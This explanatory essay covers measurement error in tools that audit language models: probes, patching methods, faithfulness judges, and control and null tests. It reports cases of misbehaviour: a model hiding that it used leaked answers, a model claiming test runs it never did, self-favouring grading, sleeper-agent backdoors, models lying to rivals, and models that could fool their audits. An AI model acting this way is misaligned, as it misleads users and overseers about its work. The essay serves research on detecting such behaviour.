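# Measurement error in audits of AI model reasoning

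## The tools, the audits and the basic terms of measurement error

Developers and outside evaluators audit language models to learn how the models reach their answers and whether they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of the evidence comes from the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and from the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Auditors can record both, but neither directly shows whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Auditors therefore use instruments, which are tools whose output stands in for something that cannot be observed directly. Measurement error is the difference between an instrument's output and the true value it stands in for. Statisticians have studied how such errors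 distort conclusions, and how to correct for them, since before computers existed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes three tests of whether the model hides what drives its answers. In the first, testers set coding tasks whose solutions could be found in the working environment, for example in a reverted code change. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. (Anthropic charts this rate both over all runs and over only the runs in which the model found the answer, and the text does not specify which rate is 70.1%.) In the second, other models ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic averaged their scores for "unfaithful thinking", which means thinking text that would surprise someone in an important way if they had seen only the output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than one recent Claude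 model and better than two others. In the third, an investigator model examined transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, a system that turns an activation into an English description of it.

Each of these answers depends on a tool. The 70.1% depends on a judgment, for each run, of whether the model used the leak and whether its final message disclosed it. The second result is an average of scores. The third relies on the autoencoder's text, as in one of Anthropic's own examples. In a chat with no means of running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs". The transcript is enough to establish that there were no runs. The evidence that the model internally registered the claim as invented is the autoencoder's text, which included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". That evidence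 is weak if the autoencoder also produces such phrases for honest reports of results. Tools can also fail without warning. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents measurements that fail by returning a plausible number instead of an error.

### Four kinds of tool

A linear probe is a small classifier. It takes an activation from a chosen layer, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a score or a label, such as "deceptive" or "honest". The weights normally come from training on labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a simple version that needs hardly any fitting. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it to detect "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger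 switches on. They averaged the activations on prompts in which an assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the score of any new activation is how far it extends along that direction.

Activation patching measures how much one component of the model, such as an attention head, contributes to an answer. The auditor runs the model on a prompt and records a number M that summarises the output, typically how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The auditor then runs the same prompt again, but overwrites the component's activation with its value from a different prompt and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The score is M in the ordinary run minus M in the patched run. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and M is the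 lead of "Paris" over "Rome". If patching in the component's activation from a prompt about Italy reduces the lead from 3.0 to 1.0, the component scores 2.0. The method gives direct causal evidence because it intervenes on the component, but it is slow because every component needs its own run.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. The model runs once on each of the two prompts, and a single backward pass then yields the gradient, the rate at which M would change if each activation moved a little. The score is

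gradient of M × (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second).

Barez and colleagues give this formula for the connections between components, where the same three passes score every connection. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but the swap may be a large change, so the score has an approximation error that activation patching does not have.

A judge of written reasoning is a program, usually another language model, that reads text and labels it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that silently depart from their task, includes its judge's prompt. The judge reads a model's reasoning and final summary, then returns a short supporting quotation and one label, from C0 (faithful reasoning and output) to C6 (reasoning that complies with the task, then an output that does not). The prompt instructs the judge to base the label on the reasoning alone,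 since two models can reach identical unfaithful summaries by different routes. The researchers collected 5,640 labels this way, from three models on 940 instances under two conditions. A different judge, or different wording in the prompt, might have produced different labels.

### Noise, bias and differential error

Statisticians write a measurement as

W = X + U

where X is the true value, W is what the tool returns and U is the error. If a transcript deserves a 4 out of 10 for concealment and the judge gives it a 6, then U is 2. One case reveals nothing about where the 2 came from. Over many cases errors form patterns, and the damage to an audit depends on the pattern.

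Random noise averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. Textbooks call this classical error. In their lecture slides *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) write the measured value as the true value plus independent noise. A constant bias is an error with the same non-zero average everywhere, as when a judge scores every model half a point too high. It leaves rankings unchanged but shifts every score, which matters if the audit has to decide whether a model stays under a fixed limit.

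Differential error is more dangerous because its size or direction depends on the groups or outcomes being compared. For example, Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them in one condition that Claude had written the transcript and in the other that another frontier model had. Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had written them. The difference is tiny, but it would favour Claude in any comparison with a rival model.

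The errors can be far larger. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two classifiers to measure whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. A Claude Sonnet judge gave an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7%, while a classifier that combined text patterns with a second language model gave 82.6%. The overall gap was 12.9 points, but it was 43 points for hints that play on sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) and 33 for "consistency" hints. If each classifier had been off by a fixed amount, the gap would have been the same for every kind of hint. So at least one classifier's error varies with the kind of hint, and that error could make models appear to acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. These figures alone are not enough to tell which classifier is at fault, or whether both are.

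Collecting more data helps with only some of this. The average of W is the average of X plus the average of U, and as cases accumulate the random part of U cancels out while the bias stays put. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample average and its long-run value, is

√((Var(X) + Var(U)) / n)

for n independent cases with classical noise. Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose X has variance 6, U has variance 3, and the judge also scores half a point too high. With 100 transcripts the standard error is 0.3, so the usual 95% interval extends about 0.6 either side of the average and will contain the truth more often than not. With 10,000 transcripts the interval shrinks to 0.06 either side, still centred half a point too high, and it will practically never contain the truth. The bigger audit is more precise and more surely wrong.

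Anthropic publishes 95% intervals with its averages over the 4,100 investigations. An error common to all the investigations would not widen these intervals. The company also notes that several differences between models in the leaked-answer test are not statistically significant because the sample was small. More runs could solve that problem, but they would not correct any errors in how the grader identifies disclosure.

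How much of the variation in a tool's output is real? The reliability ratio answers this, provided that the errors are unrelated to the true values:

reliability ratio = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

In the example, the reliability is 6/9, or 0.67, so a third of the variance in the scores is noise. In the simplest regressions, noise in an explanatory variable shrinks the estimated slope towards zero by this same factor, which is called attenuation. A constant bias adds nothing to the variance, so a badly biased tool can have a reliability near 1. Reliability also depends on the cases as well as the tool. If the same judge scored a batch of near-identical transcripts, with Var(X) equal to 1, the reliability would drop to 0.25.

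### Yes-or-no tools

Auditors often want a verdict on each case, and a detector is a probe or judge that gives one. If the behaviour is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the only possible mistakes are a miss when it is present (U = −1) and a false alarm when it is absent (U = +1). The error therefore depends on the true value, so it cannot be classical unless the detector never errs. This is also why a detector needs two accuracy figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases it leaves unflagged.

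Here is an invented audit of 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain concealment:

| | Concealment present | Concealment absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector's sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%, and its specificity is 810/900, or 90%. It flags 17% of transcripts, although the prevalence, the true share with the behaviour, is 10%. More than half of the flags are false. An auditor who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate the 10% prevalence from the 17% flag rate.

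The same detector would flag 45% of a set in which half the transcripts contain concealment, underestimating the rate instead of overestimating it. So a detector with constant sensitivity and specificity can still misstate the rate by different amounts in different groups. This may partly explain the difference between the two classifiers in *Lie to Me*.

Many detectors work by applying a cut-off to a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one that Anthropic used on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a choice. Anthropic counts the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Lowering the cut-off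 to 5 could raise the sensitivity and lower the specificity, but could not move either in the opposite direction. Whatever the cut-off, the 43% corresponds to the 170 in the table, not the 100.

### Where the methods come from

Psychologists met these problems early because they can observe intelligence only through answers to test questions. Charles Spearman published a correction for noisy measurements in 1904. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point to a later landmark of psychometrics, Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 argument that researchers must validate hidden traits indirectly, through the pattern of their relationships with other things. Medicine and epidemiology supplied sensitivity and specificity, which Jacob Yerushalmy used in 1947 to assess the reading of chest X-rays. Economists faced measurement error in surveys, where people misreport their earnings.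 In 1991, Bound and Krueger compared such reports with administrative records, an early example of using trusted values for some cases to learn how an instrument errs.

The recent revival happened because language models made labels cheap. Economists now use them to classify millions of speeches and newspaper articles. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, warn that the errors are "unlikely to be classical", because they reflect the training data and network design, and because many outputs are categories. The choice of tool can also change the result. In one exercise they describe, researchers used various GPT models and prompts to label the policy areas of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. The resulting regression estimates differed in size, statistical significance and even sign.

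Dell and Rambachan favour a random validation sample where researchers can get one. Each case in the sample has both the tool's output and a trusted label, which is a verdict the study accepts as its reference. Researchers can use the sample to estimate the tool's errors without a theory of how the tool works internally. An auditor with a judge is in much the same position as the economist, able to get verdicts easily on every transcript but trusted labels on only a few.

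Unlike a bill in Congress, a model may react to being examined. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments by hiding information about its intent or capabilities. The resulting error would be differential, and largest where the model is misaligned.

### What a probe can support

Barez and colleagues accept probes for showing that a property is present in the activations, comparing layers, suggesting hypotheses for causal methods to test, and early detection or triage. The uses they consider inappropriate include claiming that the model uses the property, inferring that a property is absent because a probe scored badly, and "Evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results". They object to these uses because activations can hold leftover information that later layers never use, a probe can pick up a feature that merely accompanies the property, and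 a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

Taken strictly, that last item would rule out deception probes in safety audits. Yet the same survey presents the sleeper-agent probe as a success and calls probing valuable for "auditing or detection". The two positions are consistent if auditors treat a probe's flag as a reason to investigate rather than as a conclusion.

The sleeper-agent probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. But an AUROC does not fix a cut-off, so it gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of the detector an auditor would run. MacDiarmid and colleagues also attribute the probe's success to the wide gap between the two groups of activations. Researchers had deliberately built the hidden policy into that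 model, and the gap may not be as wide in a model whose deception was not planted.

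## Deciding what the tool is meant to measure

In the equation W = X + U, auditors have to define the true value X before they can calculate or usefully discuss the error U. Suppose a model has seen a hint that a professor favours answer B. In its reasoning, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, works through some chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. A judge labels the reasoning 1, for "acknowledges the hint". That label is correct if X is whether the model mentions the hint, since X is then 1, but it is a false positive if X is whether the model gives the hint as a reason for its answer, since X is then 0.

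Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate its estimand. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". An audit's estimand should also be defined independently of the tool used to measure it. "Faithfulness as scored by this judge" is not a usable target, because it would make the judge perfect by definition, and any rival judge could be made perfect in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about bias, which is undefined without a parameter to recover.

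Rewording a judge's prompt can change what is being measured without anyone noticing. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on the visibility of sources in AI-generated answers, warns that a new wording may expose error in measuring the same thing or may change the task. If an auditor replaces "mentions the hint" with "relies on the hint" and the rate drops, the drop alone doesn't show how accurate the judge is, because the two phrases describe different behaviors.

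### Writing the target down

A usable measurement target specifies the behaviour, the inputs, any intervention, and the average to be taken. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, an analysis of foreign aid that follows Lundberg and colleagues' advice, lists much the same components: a hypothetical intervention, a quantity defined for each unit, and a target population.

To answer "How much does this attention head contribute to the answer?", an auditor has to specify both the intervention and the score. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists choices that researchers often leave implicit. They can replace the head's activation with zero, its mean, or its value from another prompt, and they can score the result as a probability, a difference between two answers' scores, or accuracy. Each combination defines a different quantity. *Certified Interventional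 Fidelity* (2026) adds that a patching result is an average over a population of intervention tests, so the auditor also has to say which prompt pairs and components belong to that population.

A head's measured contribution also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name at the end of a sentence. Patching one changes nothing, because the other can still supply the name, but patching both destroys the answer. The first head's contribution is zero if the target is the effect of replacing that head while everything else runs normally. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the quantity estimated by activation patching always includes such interactions. In a well-studied circuit of the small model GPT-2, they found components that the method missed or exaggerated for this reason.

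Interactions between heads can be small. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested one pair of heads in the same circuit and found that changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. But patching one head at a time generally cannot reveal how large an interaction is, so an auditor who wants to reuse a head's score after other parts of the model change has to patch the head and those parts together.

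### What each family of tools estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort questions about a model using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the topic is how a model refuses harmful requests, an associational question is whether certain activations tend to accompany refusals. An interventional question is whether overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a user got past its safeguards. Evidence for an answer on one rung does not establish an answer on a higher one.

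The table follows their account and adds a row for judges. It includes sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands.

| Tool | What people use it to find out | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution | Which inputs are responsible for the output | Local sensitivity: how fast the output changes under small changes at one input |
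| Probe | Whether the model represents or uses a concept | Decodable information: whether a classifier can read the concept from the activations |
| Activation patching | Which component is the mechanism | The average effect of one kind of replacement on the tested prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts the model computes with | A set of directions that rebuilds activations well with few active at once |
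| Judge of written reasoning | Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer | What the text states, as the judge reads it |

None of the estimates in the right-hand column is wrong in itself, but one becomes misleading when an auditor reports it as an answer to the question in the middle column. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that could read a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information such probes use, BERT's predictions of words hardly got worse, which suggests that the model barely needed it. A deception probe could likewise be accurate while reading information that the model barely uses.

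Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allows. A typical example is the claim that "the model encodes X" based on a probe. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced most of the labels, and the share drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted against a paper. The study measured what a reader could take the wording to mean, and explicitly not what the researchers intended.

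### Three classifiers, one set of reasoning traces

Tools that judge written reasoning are the clearest example of measurement without a settled target. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same set of reasoning traces. Twelve open-weight models had answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and used each classifier to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

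The simplest classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "professor" followed by "suggests", and rated 74.4% of the traces faithful. A two-stage pipeline uses the same patterns, then sends any trace without a match to three language models, which vote on it. The pipeline rated 82.6% faithful, the figure reported in *Lie to Me*, Young's companion study. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every trace on its own, rated 69.7% faithful.

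The totals hide most of the disagreement between the pipeline and Sonnet:

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Faithful to pipeline only | Faithful to Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor favours this answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (you chose this answer before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata (an answer key in hidden tags) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
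| Grader (the grading system expects this answer) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical (a stolen answer key gives this answer) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. On sycophancy hints, the two classifiers agree on 56.5% of traces, but they would agree on 53.7% if they assigned labels at random at the same rates. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06. Of the 885 traces on which the classifiers disagree, 883 differ in the same direction.

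The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

Young traces the disagreement to two concepts that are both called "faithfulness". Under the first, the reasoning only has to mention the hint. Under the second, it has to present the hint as something the answer depends on. The model that cites the professor and then "also" arrives at B is faithful in the first sense but not the second. Young concludes that the gap between the two is "construct divergence" rather than measurement error.

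### Is it a different concept or an error?

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. If mention is the right target for the pipeline and dependence the right one for Sonnet, then

pipeline rate − Sonnet rate = (true mention rate − true dependence rate) + (pipeline's error − Sonnet's error).

For sycophancy hints, the two classifiers' rates differ by 43.4 points. Perhaps 97.3% of the traces mention the hint, 53.9% depend on it, and neither classifier has a net error. Or perhaps 97.3% mention it, 80% depend on it, and Sonnet misses many of those that do. In that case, the difference between the two concepts accounts for 17.3 points and Sonnet's error for 26.1. Both explanations fit the published counts exactly. Telling them apart would require trusted labels, which Young did not have, as the paper acknowledges.

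The set-up suggests that the gap between the pipeline and Sonnet is not purely conceptual. According to *Lie to Me*, the pipeline's three voting models received the same prompt as Sonnet. That prompt asks about dependence, specifically whether the hint was "load-bearing". The pipeline calls a trace unfaithful only when its text patterns find nothing and the panel votes no on that question. So in the 722 traces that only Sonnet called faithful (26% of all 2,768 disagreements), the panel and Sonnet answered the same question differently. They may have read an ambiguous prompt differently, but Young's contrast between mention and dependence does not explain these cases.

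The judges also saw different text, because the pipeline cut each trace to 4,000 characters for the panel but gave Sonnet up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. Four thousand characters is roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments that models process), and the median trace was about that long or longer for nine of the twelve models. If a model defers to the professor in a passage that a judge never received, the judge's "no" is an error whichever concept the auditor wants to measure.

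Young's explanation looks good for sycophancy. The text patterns alone mark 96.8% of the sycophancy traces faithful and the full pipeline marks 97.3%, so nearly all of the 883 disputed traces must contain a phrase about the professor. It is still unknown how often Sonnet was right to say that the answer did not depend on that phrase. For the whole data set, it is also unclear how much the patterns and the panel each contributed to the pipeline's rate. The pattern-only rates for the five hints average about 82% when weighted by number of traces, but Young reports 74.4% overall. The panel therefore contributed either eight points or less than one, depending on which figure is correct.

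Judges can also err badly when the concept being measured stays the same. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model to detect whether reasoning mentioned a hint, and checked its output against their own manual labels. The model agreed with the labels 80% of the time, but it caught only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged did mention it. Errors of that size could produce much of the gap between Young's classifiers.

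A modest study could settle the matter by having people label a few hundred of Young's traces twice, once for mention and once for dependence, and comparing each classifier's output with the labels for the concept it is supposed to measure. Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from the tools' disagreements alone, but the usual methods assume that all the tools measure the same thing, which is disputed here.

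### A third meaning of faithfulness

Young's three classifiers assess only text. They don't measure whether the model's computation relied on the hint or whether the written reasoning affected the answer. To measure the effect of the reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and attached it to the question without the hint. The resulting rise in the probability of the hinted answer is the indirect effect, the part of the hint's influence that passes through the reasoning. Attaching reasoning written without the hint to the hinted question gives the direct effect, the part that bypasses the reasoning.

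For hints from a professor, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three smaller models on all three question sets. So reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer, for instance by arguing selectively for the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that failing to mention a hint does not prove the reasoning is unfaithful.

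They are right about the word, but that may not matter to an auditor. If the purpose is to help a human reader notice that something improper swayed the model, reasoning that carries the influence without mentioning it is a failure, and mention or dependence is the better target. If the auditor wants to know whether the reasoning was just added after the answer was fixed, the indirect effect is the better target. *Thought Branches* (2025) has a different target. It proposes resampling, which means rerunning the model from various points in its reasoning, to find where a hint starts to shift the distribution of answers.

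### A probe's coefficient against the matching intervention

With probes, researchers can sometimes calculate the gap between two targets. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) did this for sparse autoencoder features in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Researchers usually pick features by how their activity varies with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then use those features for interventions such as steering (adding some of the feature's direction to the activation) or ablation (setting the feature to zero).

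For each feature, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe whose coefficient is the expected rise in the output when the feature is one unit stronger. The output here is the log-probability of the correct answer. Multiplying the coefficient by the size of an intervention gives the change that the probe implies. They compared this with the average over prompts of

(change made to the activation) × (gradient of the output),

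which is the first-order effect of the intervention, the same kind of estimate that attribution patching makes.

A probe and an intervention can give different results even when both are exact. Suppose an activation has two entries that are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the model's output copies the second. A probe that predicts the output from the first entry fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, but adding 1 to the first entry while leaving the second alone changes the output by 0. Data collected from ordinary prompts without intervening can't show which entry the model uses, because the two are always equal in that data.

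Guo and colleagues prove that the gap always splits into three terms:

implied change − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual arises because the probe fits one straight line across prompts, while the gradient measures the model's sensitivity at each prompt. The omitted-variable term covers activity that varies with the feature in ordinary text but that the intervention doesn't change, or the reverse. It accounts for the whole gap in the toy case. The edit-gradient covariance appears when the model is most sensitive on the prompts where the intervention is largest (or smallest). It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt, but not for ablation, which removes a lot from some prompts and nothing from others.

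They tested four language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, on simple tasks such as capitals, arithmetic and indirect objects. For the median feature chosen by a standard importance test, the first-order effect of steering was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. In a separate check on features with large coefficients, the coefficient was more than 100 times the response to an actual small steering step. The gradient estimate matched that response almost exactly.

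Ablations gave a similar result. Where removing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. Much of the probe's failure comes from reading only the last position in the text, which often leads it to predict zero. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, so the probe could score worse than guessing. On three of the models, about 30% to 37% of the selected features had a real first-order effect, but the probe implied little or no change, mostly because the features were never active at the last position.

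The gradient isn't a universal reference either. When features were steered at five times their maximum observed activity, the actual response differed from the gradient-based estimate by more than half for most features. "The effect of steering" is therefore an incomplete target until the auditor specifies the steering strength. Still, because this study uses the intervention itself as a reference, it can distinguish a correct answer to a different question from a wrong answer to the same question, which Young's study could not.

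### A target quantity for one audit

Anthropic's leaked-answer test left it unclear which runs its 70.1% is a share of. An invented audit of the same behaviour could state its target like this:

| Choice | Statement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The final message does not tell the user that the submitted solution came from material found in the working environment. A remark in the chain of thought does not count as telling the user. |
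| Inputs | 200 listed coding tasks that the model passes in at most 2% of runs without the leak and at least 50% with it. |
| Intervention | Placing a working solution in the project's change history, with everything else the same. |
| Average | For each task, the share of passing runs with the behaviour, then the plain mean over the 200 tasks. |

In symbols, the target is

θ = (1/200) × Σ Pr(user not told | run passes, leak present, task t),

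where the sum runs over the tasks t.

The inputs are restricted because nobody can observe whether a particular run would have passed without the leak. If a task's pass rate is 2% without the leak and 50% with it, only about one passing run in 25 would have passed anyway, provided the leak does not otherwise change how the model works. The drawback is that θ covers only tasks the model can rarely solve honestly.

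The choice of average affects the result even when every label is correct. Suppose there are two tasks, each with 100 runs. On the first, 90 runs pass, and 81 of those don't mention the leak. On the second, 50 runs pass, and 10 of those don't mention it. The share of passing runs that don't mention the leak is 55% when averaged over the two tasks and 65% when the runs are pooled. Runs that pass without mentioning the leak make up 45.5% of all runs.

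Under this definition, each of the judge's labels on the final messages can be marked right or wrong. The judge raises a false alarm if it flags "I restored an earlier fix from the change history", which tells the user where the fix came from, and misses a case if it passes "I followed the project's existing approach", which does not. The auditor should write down rulings like these before looking at the judge's labels, because afterwards it is tempting to change the definition to match them.

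## Checking that the tool responds to the right thing

Once the target is written down, an auditor can check whether the tool's output changes when the target does. Before reading a verdict, the auditor should run the tool on a case known to have the property and on one known to lack it, confirm that the outcome has room to rise or fall, repeat the measurement with a retrained probe, and calculate the smallest effect the design could detect.

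Much of the evidence for these checks comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who collected six measurement failures from a single research programme on how language models refuse requests and represent morality. The programme used four open-weight models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), but the evidence for each failure comes from only one or two of them. The cases are therefore examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

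### A case that certainly has the property

A positive control is a case where the auditor knows the property is present. If the tool gives a low score on a positive control, its low scores on other cases are not evidence that the property is absent.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction in a model's activations that separates refusing from complying lies inside a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space spanned by directions computed from datasets of moral content. The test was to project a direction of length 1 onto the subspace and measure the length of the projection, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (fully inside). For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out one moral direction at a time and projected it onto the span of the moral directions.

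At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, these controls scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The null baseline, a set of random directions with the same pattern of variance as the activations, had a 95th percentile of 0.557, so directions that were moral by construction didn't stand out from random ones. The instrument could not have given a convincingly high score to anything moral at that token, so a low score for refusal there would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

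The cause was a shortage of dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the principal axes. It equals 15 if fifteen axes share the variance equally, and 1 if a single axis has all of it. At this token it was 14.7. In a space that small, a typical random direction has a shadow of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, on any three-dimensional subspace, which is right where the controls landed. At the tokens of the request itself the ratio was 40 or more, and the controls behaved normally. A low ratio is only a warning sign, though. GPT-OSS also had a low one, yet its moral controls beat the random directions by 0.53 to 0.48, so the control should decide.

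A positive control must also distinguish the target from anything that coincides with it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied models that were supposed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to rivals through reward training, such a probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of trials with different bits in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so an auditor who relied on the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or discarded the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright,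 so its score shows only that the information was still readable, but that is enough to show that testing a truth probe on honest cases alone does not validate it.

Some instruments have a built-in control because their outputs must add up to a known total. Reblitz-Richardson split the refusal signal at one layer of OLMo-3 into contributions from the attention heads, the other processing blocks (called MLPs) and the input embedding. The sum of the contributions divided by the actual signal should have been 1, but it was 3.05. In many language models each block adds its raw output to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. OLMo-3 rescales the output first, and the calculation had left that step out. The missing factor is

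g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

where x is the block's output, γ is a set of learned weights and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying each contribution by its block's g brought the ratio to 0.9999.

The original check passed a ratio of 3.05 because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90. The revised check accepts ratios from 0.90 to 1.10. The mistake was a bookkeeping error, separate from the approximation error of attribution patching. It affected the proportions as well as the scale, since the MLPs' share of the signal rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the repair. The parts can still be wrong when the total is correct, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

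### A case that certainly lacks it

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a version of the language model BERT whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The paper also cites studies in which other methods, including saliency maps (pictures of which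 inputs matter), sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. The auditor picks a score T, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it for the real model. Then the auditor randomises the network B times, runs the whole method on each version, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

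With 20 random versions the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

This test, run with 100 random versions of BERT, changed the results considerably. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't reliably beat probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech reliably beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model, this time randomising the layers but keeping the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, but much of the apparent map of the world was already in the embeddings.

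The right null depends on the claim. Shuffled labels show how well a probe can score when there is nothing to learn, while randomised layers show how much information was available before the trained layers did anything. For steering, the natural null is a random push of the same size. Reblitz-Richardson reports an early test in which steering Llama along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. In a later test with matched random directions, the harmfulness direction reversed none. The random directions reversed many of the replies that had started near the boundary between complying and refusing, with a 95th percentile of 61% for the smaller push and 83% for the larger. The share of reversed replies therefore did not specifically measure harmfulness.

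Nulls for probes have a longer history. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on the ELMo language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
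|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good until the control task shows how much the neural network can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that this task barely resembles language, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

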